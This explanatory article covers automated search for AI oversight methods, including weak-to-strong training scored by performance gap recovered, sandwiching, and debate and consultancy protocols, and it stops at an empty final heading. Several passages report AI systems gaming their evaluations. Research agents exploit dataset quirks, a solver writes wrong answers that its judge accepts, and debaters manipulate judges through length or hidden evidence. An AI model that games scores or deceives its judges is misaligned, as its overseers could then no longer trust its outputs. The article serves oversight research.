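# Automated search for AI oversight methods scored against hidden gold labels

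## Oversight experiments with hidden correct answers

Automated search for AI oversight methods is AI safety research in which AI agents look for better ways to supervise capable AI models. An agent proposes a method, runs it on a task and receives a score, which a separate program computes from correct answers that neither the agent nor the method may use. The approach is new. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported in April 2026 that a team of agents had far outscored two human researchers who spent a week on the same problem. The experimental designs it builds on are a few years older and were first developed to address a difficulty in studying oversight.

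### The oversight problem

Developers steer today's AI models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example is a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, but could still rate it, and training would still act on those ratings.

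*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even though hardly anyone can define what one looks like. Supervision is difficult on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding raters averages out random mistakes but does not remove an error that most raters share. Training for human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive it are the ones reviewers fail to notice.

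The same flaw hinders attempts to improve oversight. When a team tests a new way of supervising a model on the tasks that call for it, the team's only check is the human judgement that was already inadequate. If reviewers like the model's answers better than before, the answers may have improved, or their mistakes may have become more persuasive. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, concludes in a write-up of its own oversight experiments that even when a model happens to learn the right thing from poor supervision, somebody has to verify that it did, which requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

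### Known answers, withheld from the supervisor

Researchers can test oversight methods on tasks whose answers they already know, such as chess puzzles with a known best move or exam questions with an answer key, and hide those answers from the supervisor. The supervisor has to work without the answers, much as people would when overseeing a model that surpassed them, but the experimenter can use them to check how well the supervision worked. The answer that the experiment treats as correct for a given item is called its gold label. The gold label for a chess puzzle is close to a fact, but for a choice between two chatbot replies it may be only one person's preference.

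Such tasks are not hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest work that a domain expert can judge but a layperson cannot, and finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training cutoff.

Sandwiching is the earlier of the two main designs. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into a protocol and ran a first, simplified trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The name refers to the model's ability on the chosen task, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts must get the model to perform the task reliably. They may use any technique, including questioning the model, but they may not use any help from the experts, not even existing written material. The experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

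Cotra used medical advice as an example. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also from a lot of debunked research and uninformed discussion. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. They might phrase each question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Clinicians would then grade the advice to determine how well the technique worked.

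Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no one can run the outer loop once a model outperforms every expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same division of labour. The supervisor is a user who can neither fully specify nor check the software that the model writes, and an expert only evaluates.

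Bowman and colleagues also allowed an answer key to replace the experts when a task comes with one, as multiple-choice questions do. A program can then do the grading, but nobody learns how well the model could have done under expert supervision. People still have to do the supervising, which is slow. For their trial, the researchers hired ten participants and collected answers to only 100 questions on each of two tasks.

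### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues also ran their experiments without human supervisors. In weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger model stands in for a system that outperforms its supervisor. The researchers then measure how much of the larger model's ability comes through when all its supervision comes from the smaller one. The setup is an analogy, and they warn that small models may make different kinds of mistakes than people would.

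The procedure rests on a few standard terms of machine learning:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task.
- Zero-shot prompting means putting a task to a model in words, with no worked examples and no further training.
- A validation set is a collection of items that researchers use during development to choose between versions of a method.
- A test set is a collection of items that they keep back for the final measurement.

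An experiment involves three fine-tuned models, one of which is the weak supervisor, a small model fine-tuned on gold labels. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping items about the same question or passage together, and trained the supervisor on one half. Its predictions for the other half were the weak labels, since its predictions for items it had trained on would have been unrealistically good.

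The strong student is a larger model that the researchers fine-tune on the weak labels. Some of these labels are wrong, and the training data doesn't mark which ones.

The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on gold labels. It represents the best the large model could do on the task with perfect supervision.

All three models then answer the same test set, and the scorer checks their answers against the gold labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that a method closes. It is 0 when the student is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

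A student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels, errors included, so it is not obvious that it should ever beat the supervisor. A student that copied the labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, should also have some usable information about whether a piece of code follows its instructions. On this account, the weak labels only have to indicate the intended task, and fairly inaccurate labels can do that. In their experiments, students beat their supervisors in almost every case, by margins that varied widely between tasks.

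Zero-shot prompting belongs in the comparison for the same reason. If the model already has the ability, a plain request may bring it out without a supervisor. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some large models did worse after training under a much weaker supervisor than with no fine-tuning, so training can make a student worse even when it still outperforms its supervisor.

### Who sees what

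Suppose a user has asked a chatbot to reword a letter of complaint, and the dataset holds two candidate replies, of which a human rater preferred the first. In the format that Burns and colleagues use, the gold label is 1 if the rater chose the second reply and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

The weak supervisor assigns the numbers s₁ and s₂ to the two replies, and the weak label is σ(s₂ − s₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. With s₁ = 0.4 and s₂ = 1.2, the weak label is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The supervisor wrongly favours the second reply, giving it a 69 per cent chance of being the better one, and the student trains on that label. The table shows how such items move through the experiment and adds the research agent, an AI model that proposes methods, runs experiments and reads scores with little human direction.

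| Party | May it see gold labels? | What it receives in the chat example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Only for the items it trains on | Request, two replies and the rater's choice for its own half of the data; request and replies alone for the other half |
| Strong student | No | Request, two replies and the weak label (0.69) |
| Scorer | Yes, for the test set | The student's predictions and the raters' choices |
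| Experimenter | Yes, but may not build them into a method | Everything |
| Research agent | No | Requests, replies and weak labels, then one score for a whole batch of predictions |

In sandwiching the supervisor's row is stricter, since the non-experts get no gold labels whatever.

Experimenters have the gold labels but should not use them to decide when to stop training. A student's accuracy often rises early in training and then falls as it learns the supervisor's errors, so anyone with the gold labels could stop at the peak. When Burns and colleagues tried this, it raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat comparisons and 15 on standard language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call it cheating and rule it out as a method because there would be no gold labels in the situation the experiment imitates. EleutherAI has a legitimate alternative, using a validation set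 with weak labels to decide when to stop.

Access to gold labels can also be subtler. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against gold labels many times during development. As a safeguard, they held back both GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks.

### Why the design suits automated search

A research agent needs a quick way to tell, without asking anyone, whether its latest idea was better than the one before. This is possible in weak-to-strong training, unlike in most AI safety work, because a program can compute PGR as a single number. Wen and colleagues call such a task "outcome-gradable". They removed the gold labels from the agents' working environment and had the agents send their predictions to a remote server, which returned only the score. They also used small models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, so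 that each fine-tuning run took under two hours.

Doing without human participants helps as much as having a numerical score. Burns and colleagues had already listed fast feedback among the advantages of their design, and noted that it works with any task and any model pair (a weak supervisor and a strong student). A research team can therefore package a dataset, its splits, a model pair and a scoring rule as a testbed and run many experiments on it in parallel. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the April experiment, says the researchers chose the problem for its single objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are less neat.

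An agent that never reads a gold label still learns something about the labels each time it receives a score, and it may request many scores. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set. A method's score can rise because the method draws out what the strong model is able to do, in which case it might also work elsewhere, or because it exploits a regularity in one dataset or a peculiarity of one model pair.

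The tasks that people most want to supervise have no gold labels, so nobody could repeat the search on them, and a method would have to work without further development. It therefore needs to transfer, meaning that its gain reappears on datasets, model pairs or kinds of task that were not used to develop it. Anthropic cautions that its agents tended to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they were given. The central question about automated search is whether it finds oversight methods that transfer or methods that fit only the testbeds on which the agents found them.

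## How the score is computed and what it measures

The formula for PGR uses the test results of all three models:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of the test items correctly and the ceiling 80 per cent. A student at 64.6 per cent has gained 4.6 of the possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student at 79.4 per cent has gained 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.23 for their human researchers and 0.97 for their agents, but the accuracies in this example are invented. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

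The three terms can be accuracies or other measures of performance. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses excess risk, the difference between a model's expected error and the lowest achievable error. The same three models can have a different PGR under each measure.

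### Small gaps and noisy scores

A test set is only a sample of the possible items, so any measured accuracy differs slightly from the accuracy over all of them. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a student that scores 80 per cent on 2,000 items, this is about 0.9 percentage points.

PGR divides the standard error in accuracy by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A standard error of 0.9 points becomes 0.045 of PGR if the gap is 20 points, but 0.18 if the gap is 5 points. With the 5-point gap, the usual 95 per cent margin of about two standard errors is ±0.36, so a student that had really closed half the gap could easily score 0.2 or 0.8. To reduce the standard error to 0.045, the experimenter would need 16 times as many test items, or 32,000.

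This calculation covers only the student. The supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies also have errors, although some of the error cancels when all three models answer the same items. Retraining the student with a different random seed also changes its accuracy. This noise matters more in a search, because an agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep one that is high partly by chance.

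A maths experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) had a fairly small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The supervisor solved 11.4 per cent of the problems and the ceiling was 19.6 per cent, so a 0.2-point change in accuracy changed the PGR by 0.024. Two of the students solved 21.2 and 21.8 per cent, giving PGRs of 1.20 and 1.27.

PGRs are also hard to compare across supervisors because the denominator depends on the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models but concludes that the differences between them offer no meaningful insight.

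If the supervisor outperforms the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the score makes no sense. For example, if the supervisor scores 70 per cent, the ceiling 68 and the student 66, the student is the worst of the three but has a PGR of 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the score blank on two of four datasets for one model pair.

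### Problems with the ceiling and the floor

The strong ceiling comes from one training run with particular settings, so it may be lower than the best performance the model can reach. Against a supervisor at 60 per cent and a ceiling at 80, a student at 75 has a PGR of 0.75. If careless tuning had left the ceiling at 76, the same student would score 0.94. The risk of an inflated score is greater in automated search, where agents may spend hundreds of hours improving students while the ceiling stays fixed.

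The ceiling can also move, because some methods improve any model, whether it then trains on weak labels or gold ones. Burns and colleagues found this with generative fine-tuning, in which they first trained a model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, leaving out the raters' preferences. This helped students on the chat comparison task, but it also helped models trained on gold labels, so they added the same step when training the ceiling model. If such a step lifted a student from 70 to 74 per cent and the ceiling from 80 to 83, with the supervisor still at 60, PGR would rise from 0.50 to 0.61. It would appear to rise to 0.70 if the old ceiling were used. In the actual experiment, PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points after the adjustment.

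The same reasoning applies to some of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found. One combines the predictions of 16 separately trained students. Combining models often helps when they are trained on gold labels too, so a strict comparison would set the ceiling using 16 combined models trained on gold labels.

Students sometimes score above the ceiling, which gives a PGR above 1. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined several weak models into one supervisor, and got this result on a set of science questions when GPT-2-medium models supervised the larger GPT-2-large. They describe it as the ambitious aim of weak-to-strong research. It may also mean that the ceiling was low. In the maths experiment above, the ceiling model failed on four problems out of five, which left plenty of room for a different training procedure to do better. A PGR above 1 shows at least that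 the ceiling was not the limit of the model's ability.

In *EnsemW2S*, the floor of the scale is also ambiguous, because the method improves the supervisor as well as the student. On ARC, another set of science questions, a single weak model scored 54.02 per cent, the combined supervisor 57.04, the student 58.70 and the ceiling 59.39. The student's PGR is 0.87 if the single model is the floor and 0.71 if the combined supervisor is.

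When the test data differ from the training data, there is more than one reasonable ceiling, and a method can look almost perfect against one but fall well short of another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer. On the kind of data they had trained on, students using the paper's own method beat the ceiling by 0.11 points on average. On unfamiliar kinds of data, they scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on gold labels for that data. A strong model trained on gold labels for the original data also fell short, by 5.22 points, so nearly all of the students' loss came from the change of data and only about a quarter of a point came from weak supervision.

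PGR also doesn't compare the student with a strong model trained directly on the gold-labelled items used to make the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes a second measure that does, the outperforming ratio. It divides the excess risk of the directly trained model by that of the student, so a value below 1 means direct training is better. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' maths tests, an ordinary student and a directly trained model both scored 62.90 per cent, even though the student's PGR was 0.28. The comparison matters to anyone who has a small set of reliable labels, but less for the oversight problem, where the gold labels are used only to produce a flawed supervisor.

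### Three sources of a high score

A student can earn a high PGR for several reasons. Take a testbed of paired chatbot replies, with human raters' preferences as the gold labels. At least three kinds of method could do well on it:

- A method can make better use of the weak labels. It might look for labels that do not fit the pattern of the others and give them less weight in training.
- A method can draw out what the strong model already knows and ignore the weak labels. It might simply ask the model which reply is better.
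- A method can exploit a regularity of the dataset. If the raters usually preferred the longer reply, it might always choose the longer one.

An experimenter could tell these apart by changing one part of the experiment at a time and running the method again. The table shows what should happen to the student's accuracy. (PGR would not work for the second change, which removes the gap between supervisor and ceiling.)

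| Change to the experiment | Better use of weak labels | Strong model's own knowledge | Dataset regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weak labels with coin flips | Collapses | No change | No change |
| Replace the strong model with one no better than the supervisor | Usually falls | Falls | No change |
| Choose pairs of replies of equal length | Little change | Little change | Collapses |

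Real methods often mix these sources. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that consistently divides the replies into two groups. The search uses no labels, so it cannot determine which group holds the better replies. The method then chooses the assignment that agrees with the majority of the weak labels. At that step, thousands of weak labels supply a single yes-or-no answer, and the rest comes from the strong model. The method uses the labels again later to decide which items to train on.

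There is good evidence that weak labels can contribute more than that. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until the set was only as accurate as a weak model's labels. Student models trained on this set became substantially more accurate than the labels in it, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

Another test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity without changing the model. A probe trained on gold labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy across several language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent when the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82 per cent for full fine-tuning on gold labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity. Training the probe requires gold labels, so this procedure is a diagnostic rather than an oversight method.

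Even a method that depends on the weak labels needs a strong model that has already learned enough. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Checkpoints surpassed their supervisors only once pre-training had progressed far enough. In their mathematical analysis, a strong model that starts from random settings can fail to learn a hard task even from gold labels, and so end up worse than the weak supervisor.

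Better use of weak labels is the clearest case of progress on oversight, because people who supervise very capable models will make flawed judgements. A method that learns from those judgements still has to cope with the errors people make, which are unlikely to be random.

The score also credits methods that draw out what the model already knows. Wen and colleagues deliberately accepted methods that don't use generalisation from weak labels. If a plain question produces the right answer, a more elaborate procedure is unnecessary. But when a method ignores the supervisor, nothing in it ties the model's answers to what the supervisor wants. It works only if the model already has the right concept and reports it honestly. Burns and colleagues say their own plans for aligning advanced AI similarly assume that the original model is not deceptive and that the concepts people care about come naturally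 to it. A high PGR on chat preferences is weak evidence that these assumptions will hold for a much more capable model.

Exploiting a regularity in the dataset does not improve oversight. A rule based on length, for example, can't identify the better reply when length no longer correlates with quality. This is a practical problem, since Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to solve the maths and coding testbeds without using either the weak labels or the strong model's abilities.

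### Pretraining leakage and imitation saliency

Even a method that works for the right reasons may score higher in the experiment than it would in real oversight. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their setup and people supervising superhuman models, both of which probably bias the score upwards.

One difference between the experiment and supervising a superhuman model is called pretraining leakage. A language model's original training, or pretraining, uses a vast amount of human writing, which probably includes questions much like those in the test sets, along with people's correct answers. The strong model has therefore already seen examples of the performance that the experiment tries to elicit. A superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Its knowledge might be latent, meaning that the model acquired it indirectly and never saw it written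 down, and latent knowledge may be harder to elicit.

The other difference is imitation saliency, or how easily a student can learn to predict its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they train on so much human text. If humans supervise such a model, it might learn to give the answer a person would give, including the mistakes. Today's strong models have had no comparable training in predicting small models. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did.

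In an extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict, so the student could imitate the supervisor by repeating it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions had reached a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but its average fell to 0.046 in this test, though it still helped on several tasks.

A student's results depend on the kind of errors in its weak labels as well as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but errors in different places, such as on the longest items or on random ones, and the students' results varied widely. A PGR measured with one kind of supervisor may therefore not predict well the PGR with another kind, such as a human, even if the two are equally accurate.

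To test whether leakage explained their results, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO models, which had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged, trained a linear probe on top using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the result on another 10,000.

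| DINO model | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen labelled examples of the task. Leakage therefore cannot be the only explanation for weak-to-strong gains, but the result does not show how much it adds to scores on language tasks. The table also shows why PGR should not replace accuracy. ViT-B/8 produced the more accurate student but had the lower PGR, because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

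### The few-shot objection

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples into a model's prompt, with no further training. Burns and colleagues tested it on seven language tasks. On many of them, five examples with gold labels brought the largest models close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest students matched or beat ordinary weak-to-strong training.

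These results raise the objection that PGR credits weak-to-strong training for achieving very little. If five examples recover much of the gap, the strong model's knowledge was already easy to elicit. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80, and a prompt alone brings the strong model to 75. A new training method that reaches 77 has a PGR of 0.85, but the prompt alone already achieves a PGR of 0.75.

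Burns and colleagues accept that a prompt can elicit much of what the largest models know about these tasks, but they argue that the problem remains because prompts with weak labels did worse than prompts with gold labels. Fine-tuning with their confidence objective also generally outperformed prompting with weak labels. Their main argument is that leakage probably helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. Prompting works especially well when the task resembles something in the training text, which superhuman tasks may not. On this view, prompting looks better in the experiment than it would in real oversight.

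This last point is a conjecture that they said they hoped to test. The image experiment supports part of it, because weak supervision worked on models that cannot be prompted, but it did not compare how leakage affects the two approaches. Until someone makes that comparison, a PGR is hard to interpret without the score of a good prompt on the same testbed. Wen and colleagues included a highly optimised zero-shot prompt among their baselines, and most of the baselines scored only around 0.2.

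## Sandwiching experiments as a target for search

Sandwiching can also give a research agent a number to raise. A judge, who is either a person or a weaker model, has to settle on an answer after consulting the strong model in a prescribed way, known as the protocol. The simplest score for a protocol is the judge's accuracy against the gold labels. That figure means little without three others:

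- The judge's accuracy alone shows whether the protocol helped.
- The strong model's accuracy alone shows whether the judge added anything. If it is just as high, the judge could have copied the model's answers.
- Expert accuracy shows how much room for improvement remained. If a dataset has gold labels but no expert results, the top of the scale is 100 per cent.

Bowman and colleagues reported all four in their 2022 trial. One group of participants answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to professional level. Another group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant and restart the conversation whenever they doubted its answers.

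| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four participants with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. When the gap is measured from the model's best unaided result instead, the figures are 40% and 37%. These lower figures are a better guide to what the people contributed.

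The trial differed from real oversight. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants in each group for doing too well without help, since sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the MMLU group's vote carried the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

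With 100 questions per condition, the 78 per cent vote has a standard error of about 4 points, so an agent could not reliably tell two similar protocols apart.

### A model in the judge's place

Researchers can run the experiment much faster by using a weaker model as the judge, which is called artificial sandwiching. A study with human participants usually takes weeks to set up, while a program that calls a few models can finish in hours. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

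The judge's errors may differ from people's, as with the small supervisors in weak-to-strong training. A search may therefore favour protocols that correct the judge's errors but not people's.

The substitution can also remove the conflict that makes oversight difficult. If the judge and the strong model are small and large versions of the same helpful assistant, the judge does best by asking for the answer and accepting it. The experimenter therefore has to give the judge a reason for distrust, usually by instructing a strong model to argue for a wrong answer.

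### Debate and consultancy

Two protocols, debate and consultancy, do this. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases.

In many of the early experiments, the debaters could read a QuALITY story, but the judge saw only their arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*, human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 60 per cent.

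Consultancy did worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors by human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a 2024 experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Hiding the passage from the judge favours debate, because the debaters can pass on information the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than better checking.

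*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. According to summaries by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy there, and when nothing was hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

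*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the hidden text an artificial barrier. It proposes a different protocol, in which the two models work together to find the source of their disagreement.

### Scoring a protocol

Random consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. Their counterexample is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols on accuracy, although it involves no oversight.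 An agent told to maximise judge accuracy could easily find a similar protocol.

Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better a model does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero.

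The benchmark's first experiment used 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. It scored protocols with a version of ASD based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but it beat a judge who heard no arguments by much less than it beat consultancy. A judge who could question a consultant did worse than one with no consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the exchange made this judge easier to manipulate. They also propose looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, because a capable system might need only one undetected failure to do serious damage.

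### Experiments with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the problem and a proposed solution. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. In the baseline, the first model defended its own answer without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it had judged false. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves every solution scores badly.

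Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no significant effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic in those pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues say that, with only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain the results.

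In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters as well. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

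The researchers then had the same model play a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as 45 per cent of the performance gap recovered (PGR), but they measure that gap from the score of the model trained without a critic. The judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the problems. If the gap is measured from the judge's score, as in weak-to-strong training, PGR is 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without it.

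Carro and colleagues ran debates for both human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy made no significant difference.

Results for model judges varied widely. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

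These models started from much higher accuracy than the people did, so the comparison is uneven. The researchers also prompted models with true or false beliefs, which brought the starting accuracy of five commercial models close to 50 per cent. Debate then significantly improved accuracy in two of them. An agent that used Gemma as its judge would have rejected a protocol that helped people.

### What an agent could change

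A research agent could work on almost every part of such a protocol. Existing experiments give some idea of which changes matter.

| Part of the protocol | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn structure | Two or four turns; speaking simultaneously or in sequence | No significant effect on ASD for Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues |
| Turn structure | No rebuttals after the opening arguments | No measurable change for Elasky and colleagues |
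| Debate prompts | A simpler prompt | Debate's gain in one pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points for Elasky and colleagues |
| Judge instructions | Prompting the judge with a prior belief | Gemini 2.5 Pro's change after debate went from −0.5 to +9.9 points for Carro and colleagues |
| Aggregation | Confidence-weighted votes of human judges | Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent for Carro and colleagues |
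| Aggregation | Three copies of one model forced to agree | Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent for Carro and colleagues |
| Debater training | No word limit on the critic | The critic wrote at length and won almost every case for Kenton and colleagues |

Prompt wording affected results more than the number of turns in these experiments. An agent can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so the protocols are convenient to search. But if a simpler prompt can halve a protocol's measured gain, a search may mostly find wording that suits one judge.

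Short debates on fairly easy problems may also be a poor test of turn structure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in the original theory of debate, extra turns help only with harder classes of problem.

### Why the score is harder to trust

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor usually labels the data before the method runs, so the method can't affect the labels. A debate judge, however, reads text that the protocol produces, so changing the protocol can improve or degrade the supervision. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic won by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

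Gold labels would expose that failure, because the judge's accuracy would fall, but not a search that made the dishonest debater less convincing. For example, an agent allowed to rewrite both debaters' prompts could instruct them to concede any point that the evidence contradicts. The debater with the wrong answer would then lose more often, so both judge accuracy and ASD would rise. But the protocol would offer no protection against a model that ignored the instruction.

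A safer design would put the dishonest debater outside the agent's control, or train it to win against each new protocol. Training takes much longer than rewriting a prompt, so the search would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

Even if the agent cannot alter the dishonest debater, that debater may imitate a deceptive model poorly. Developers train current models to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters might end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a consistent line of argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all results of this kind assume current models can simulate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

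More capable models could also change the result. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a research note on debate training, raises the concern that on hard-to-verify questions, models' persuasiveness will grow faster than their accuracy. But Khan and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues both found that debate favoured the truth more strongly when the debaters were more persuasive. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they could not test the cases that cause the most concern.

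### Automated searches so far

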